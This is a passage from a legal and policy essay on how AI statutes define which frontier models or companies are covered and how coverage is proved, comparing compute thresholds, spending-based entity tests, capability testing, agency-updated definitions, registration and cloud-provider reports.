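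The cost of wrongly covering a model is also uncertain. Maldonado calls it a "compliance tax" and adds that covering too many models makes an exceptional set of rules less targeted. The cost varies by company, because one that already has a safety framework for a larger model can extend it cheaply, while a company covered for the first time has to write one. A penalty makes the mistake more expensive, so under the formula a $1 million fine would require stronger evidence than an order to publish a document.

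Courts set the standard of proof for a whole class of cases rather than for each case individually. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), which concerned taking children permanently from their parents, the U.S. Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence in all such proceedings. It explained that standards of proof should reflect the risk of error in typical cases, not unusual ones. A company also needs to know before trial what standard of proof the case against it must meet.

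Another objection to using the formula in coverage disputes is that estimating *b* would require the judge to decide how dangerous the model is. Two models with the same operation count and equally good evidence could then get different results because one seemed more dangerous, even though the legislature chose a definition that doesn't depend on danger. The formula is more useful to a legislature choosing one standard for all models.

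### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes covering companies rather than models, which would avoid most arguments about operation counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect those arguments to get worse. For instance, if a model keeps learning after release, the operations used to run it might count as training. And if a covered model discovers a design that lets its developer train a powerful successor with little computation, someone will have to decide whether the successor is covered. States could give different answers even if their statutes look alike.

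Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Under the ordinary rule, the state would have to prove the spending, mostly from accounts and budgets. It would do this once a year for each company instead of once for each model, and they estimate that only five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

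Close cases would still arise. A company that spent $1.2 billion might claim that $300 million of it went to ad-ranking software. Under the sample text, work counts if its "express or foreseeable aim" is a model with broad abilities comparable to human cognition. That test is vaguer than a count of operations. Such a case would involve accountants as well as engineers as experts.

A company could try to avoid coverage by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, for example through the "integrated enterprise" test in labour law, and that evasion would be obvious among so few companies. They acknowledge that their approach would miss a company that spends only $200 million and still trains a dangerous model, and that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier.

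Regulating companies this way requires a new statute, but SB 53 already takes this approach in part. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that most of the law's requirements depend on its revenue test. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a hybrid under which training one model above 10^26 operations would bring all of a company's risky activities under the law. The state could then rely on the company's largest model to show that the law applies and ignore the borderline ones.

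A proposed California ballot measure would create a commission to oversee "frontier AI companies", according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). The text published by the California Attorney General's Office covers a company only if it is large enough and has either its main frontier research site in California or at least 100 people there who work mainly on frontier AI. The commission might have to prove how many employees in the state work mainly on frontier AI, and a company with its main research site elsewhere could keep 99 of them in California without being covered.

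### Compute first, then tests

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using compute as a filter for closer scrutiny, and Arnold and Bernardo suggest following it with capability tests. The error-cost formula shows why two stages can be better than one. Suppose failing to catch a dangerous model costs $9.5 million on average. Testing that costs $500,000 is worthwhile once there is a 5 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, while full safety duties that cost $5 million are worthwhile only above about 34 per cent. A legislature can therefore require tests for many models on weak evidence and reserve the expensive duties for those the tests show to be dangerous.

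At the first stage, the state would prove the operation count or the developer would report it. At the second stage, the burden depends on how the statute treats the test results. If passing the tests earns an exemption, the developer has to show that its model passed. If the duties begin only after a finding of dangerous capability, the regulator has to prove that capability. Arnold and Bernardo describe both kinds of rule. One would exempt a model that had not materially contributed to a particular risk after months of use. Another would exempt open-source systems unless someone showed that they materially increased a risk and that no lighter restriction would be adequate.

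The filter would miss some dangerous models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a tool for designing drugs. When researchers set it to search for toxic molecules instead of safe ones, it found tens of thousands in under six hours. A separate, lower threshold for biological models would help, though it would also cover more harmless research.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a capability-based trigger also rewards developers for not investigating whether their models have dangerous abilities. Mandatory outside testing reduces this problem, but testers usually have contracts with the companies they assess, as Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told California senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay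 on good terms with AI companies. The governor's panel suggested that the state consider assigning the auditors itself.

California now regulates who may audit AI systems but does not require developers to get an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The second stage would therefore need another statute. The European Commission can already evaluate models, so the main change there would be using test results to decide coverage more often.

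### A definition that a federal body updates

Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works with AI companies on testing and standards, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. In an enforcement case, the government would have to prove that the model met the definition in force at the relevant time. A developer could instead challenge the definition itself, so disputes might shift from individual models to the center's choice of tests.

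A company that expected a stricter definition in June could release its model in May, unless the statute applied the new definition to existing models. It could also lobby for tests on which its own models score badly. Arnold and Bernardo recommend fixed review dates and a clause limiting updates to the law's original purpose. Their sample clause would let an agency add only models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that substantially increase a specified harm. A developer could then dispute whether its model leads any domain.

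Maldonado's proposal depends on Congress giving the center power over the definition, because an agency can amend only its own regulations, as Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023) explain in *Defining “Frontier AI”*. Without a statute, the center's definition would be only advisory.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes that Congress exempt a licensing scheme from the usual public comment process and White House review, so that rules could keep up with the technology. The exemption would also remove the stage at which a small developer could point out that a new test covers harmless models. The paper also advises Congress to specify when a company becomes entitled to a licence, because constitutional due process protects people from losing an entitlement without fair procedures.

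### Registration, advance rulings and cloud reports

Three smaller changes could reduce the number of disputes while keeping the present definitions:

| Proposal | Who would prove what | Likely evasion | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration below the threshold | The developer reports its count; the state proves that an unregistered company should have registered | Staying silent, or stopping just below the lower figure | A new statute |
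| Advance rulings | The developer supplies the facts; the state later has to show that they were wrong or have changed | Describing a smaller run than the one planned | A statute that binds the attorney general to the answer |
| Reports from cloud providers | The provider reports chips and hours; the developer explains how it used them | Splitting a run among providers, or using private or foreign data centres | A federal or state statute |

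Registration would be more useful if it began at 3 × 10^25 operations, because the state could then see which companies were approaching 10^26. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2024 federal bill, would have required developers of smaller models to register and run benchmarks, and developers of larger ones to get a permit. A permit requirement shifts the burden to the developer without any special rule about proof, because the developer has to satisfy an official before it can begin.

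Advance rulings work best for questions of law. A company planning to use 9.5 × 10^25 operations for training and another 10^25 to write synthetic data could ask whether the second amount counts toward the statute's threshold. If so, the company could prepare a framework or reduce the run before spending the money. A ruling could not establish how many operations the run would use, so the company would still need to keep its logs.

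In 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed two rules, one requiring AI developers to file reports and the other requiring cloud companies to identify foreign customers who train large models. Both implemented Executive Order 14110, and its revocation left their future uncertain. The customer rule covered only foreign transactions, so Congress would probably have to pass a law before the department could demand similar reports about American transactions.

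Because cloud reports would not show utilisation, a legislature could add a rebuttable presumption that chips run at 50 per cent of their peak speed. The run on 100,000 chips for 30 days would then count as 1.28 × 10^26 operations unless the company's logs showed less. A company with good records could easily rebut the presumption, which would give other companies a reason to start keeping them.

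The reports would not show what the chips were doing. It could help if developers disclosed how much computing they use to automate AI development, as the governor's panel in California recommended, according to Jefferson Public Radio. If that included the computing an older model used to write training data, the attorney general in the fictional New York case would not have had to guess between 1.5 and 3 × 10^25 operations, though she would still have had to persuade a judge that those operations count.
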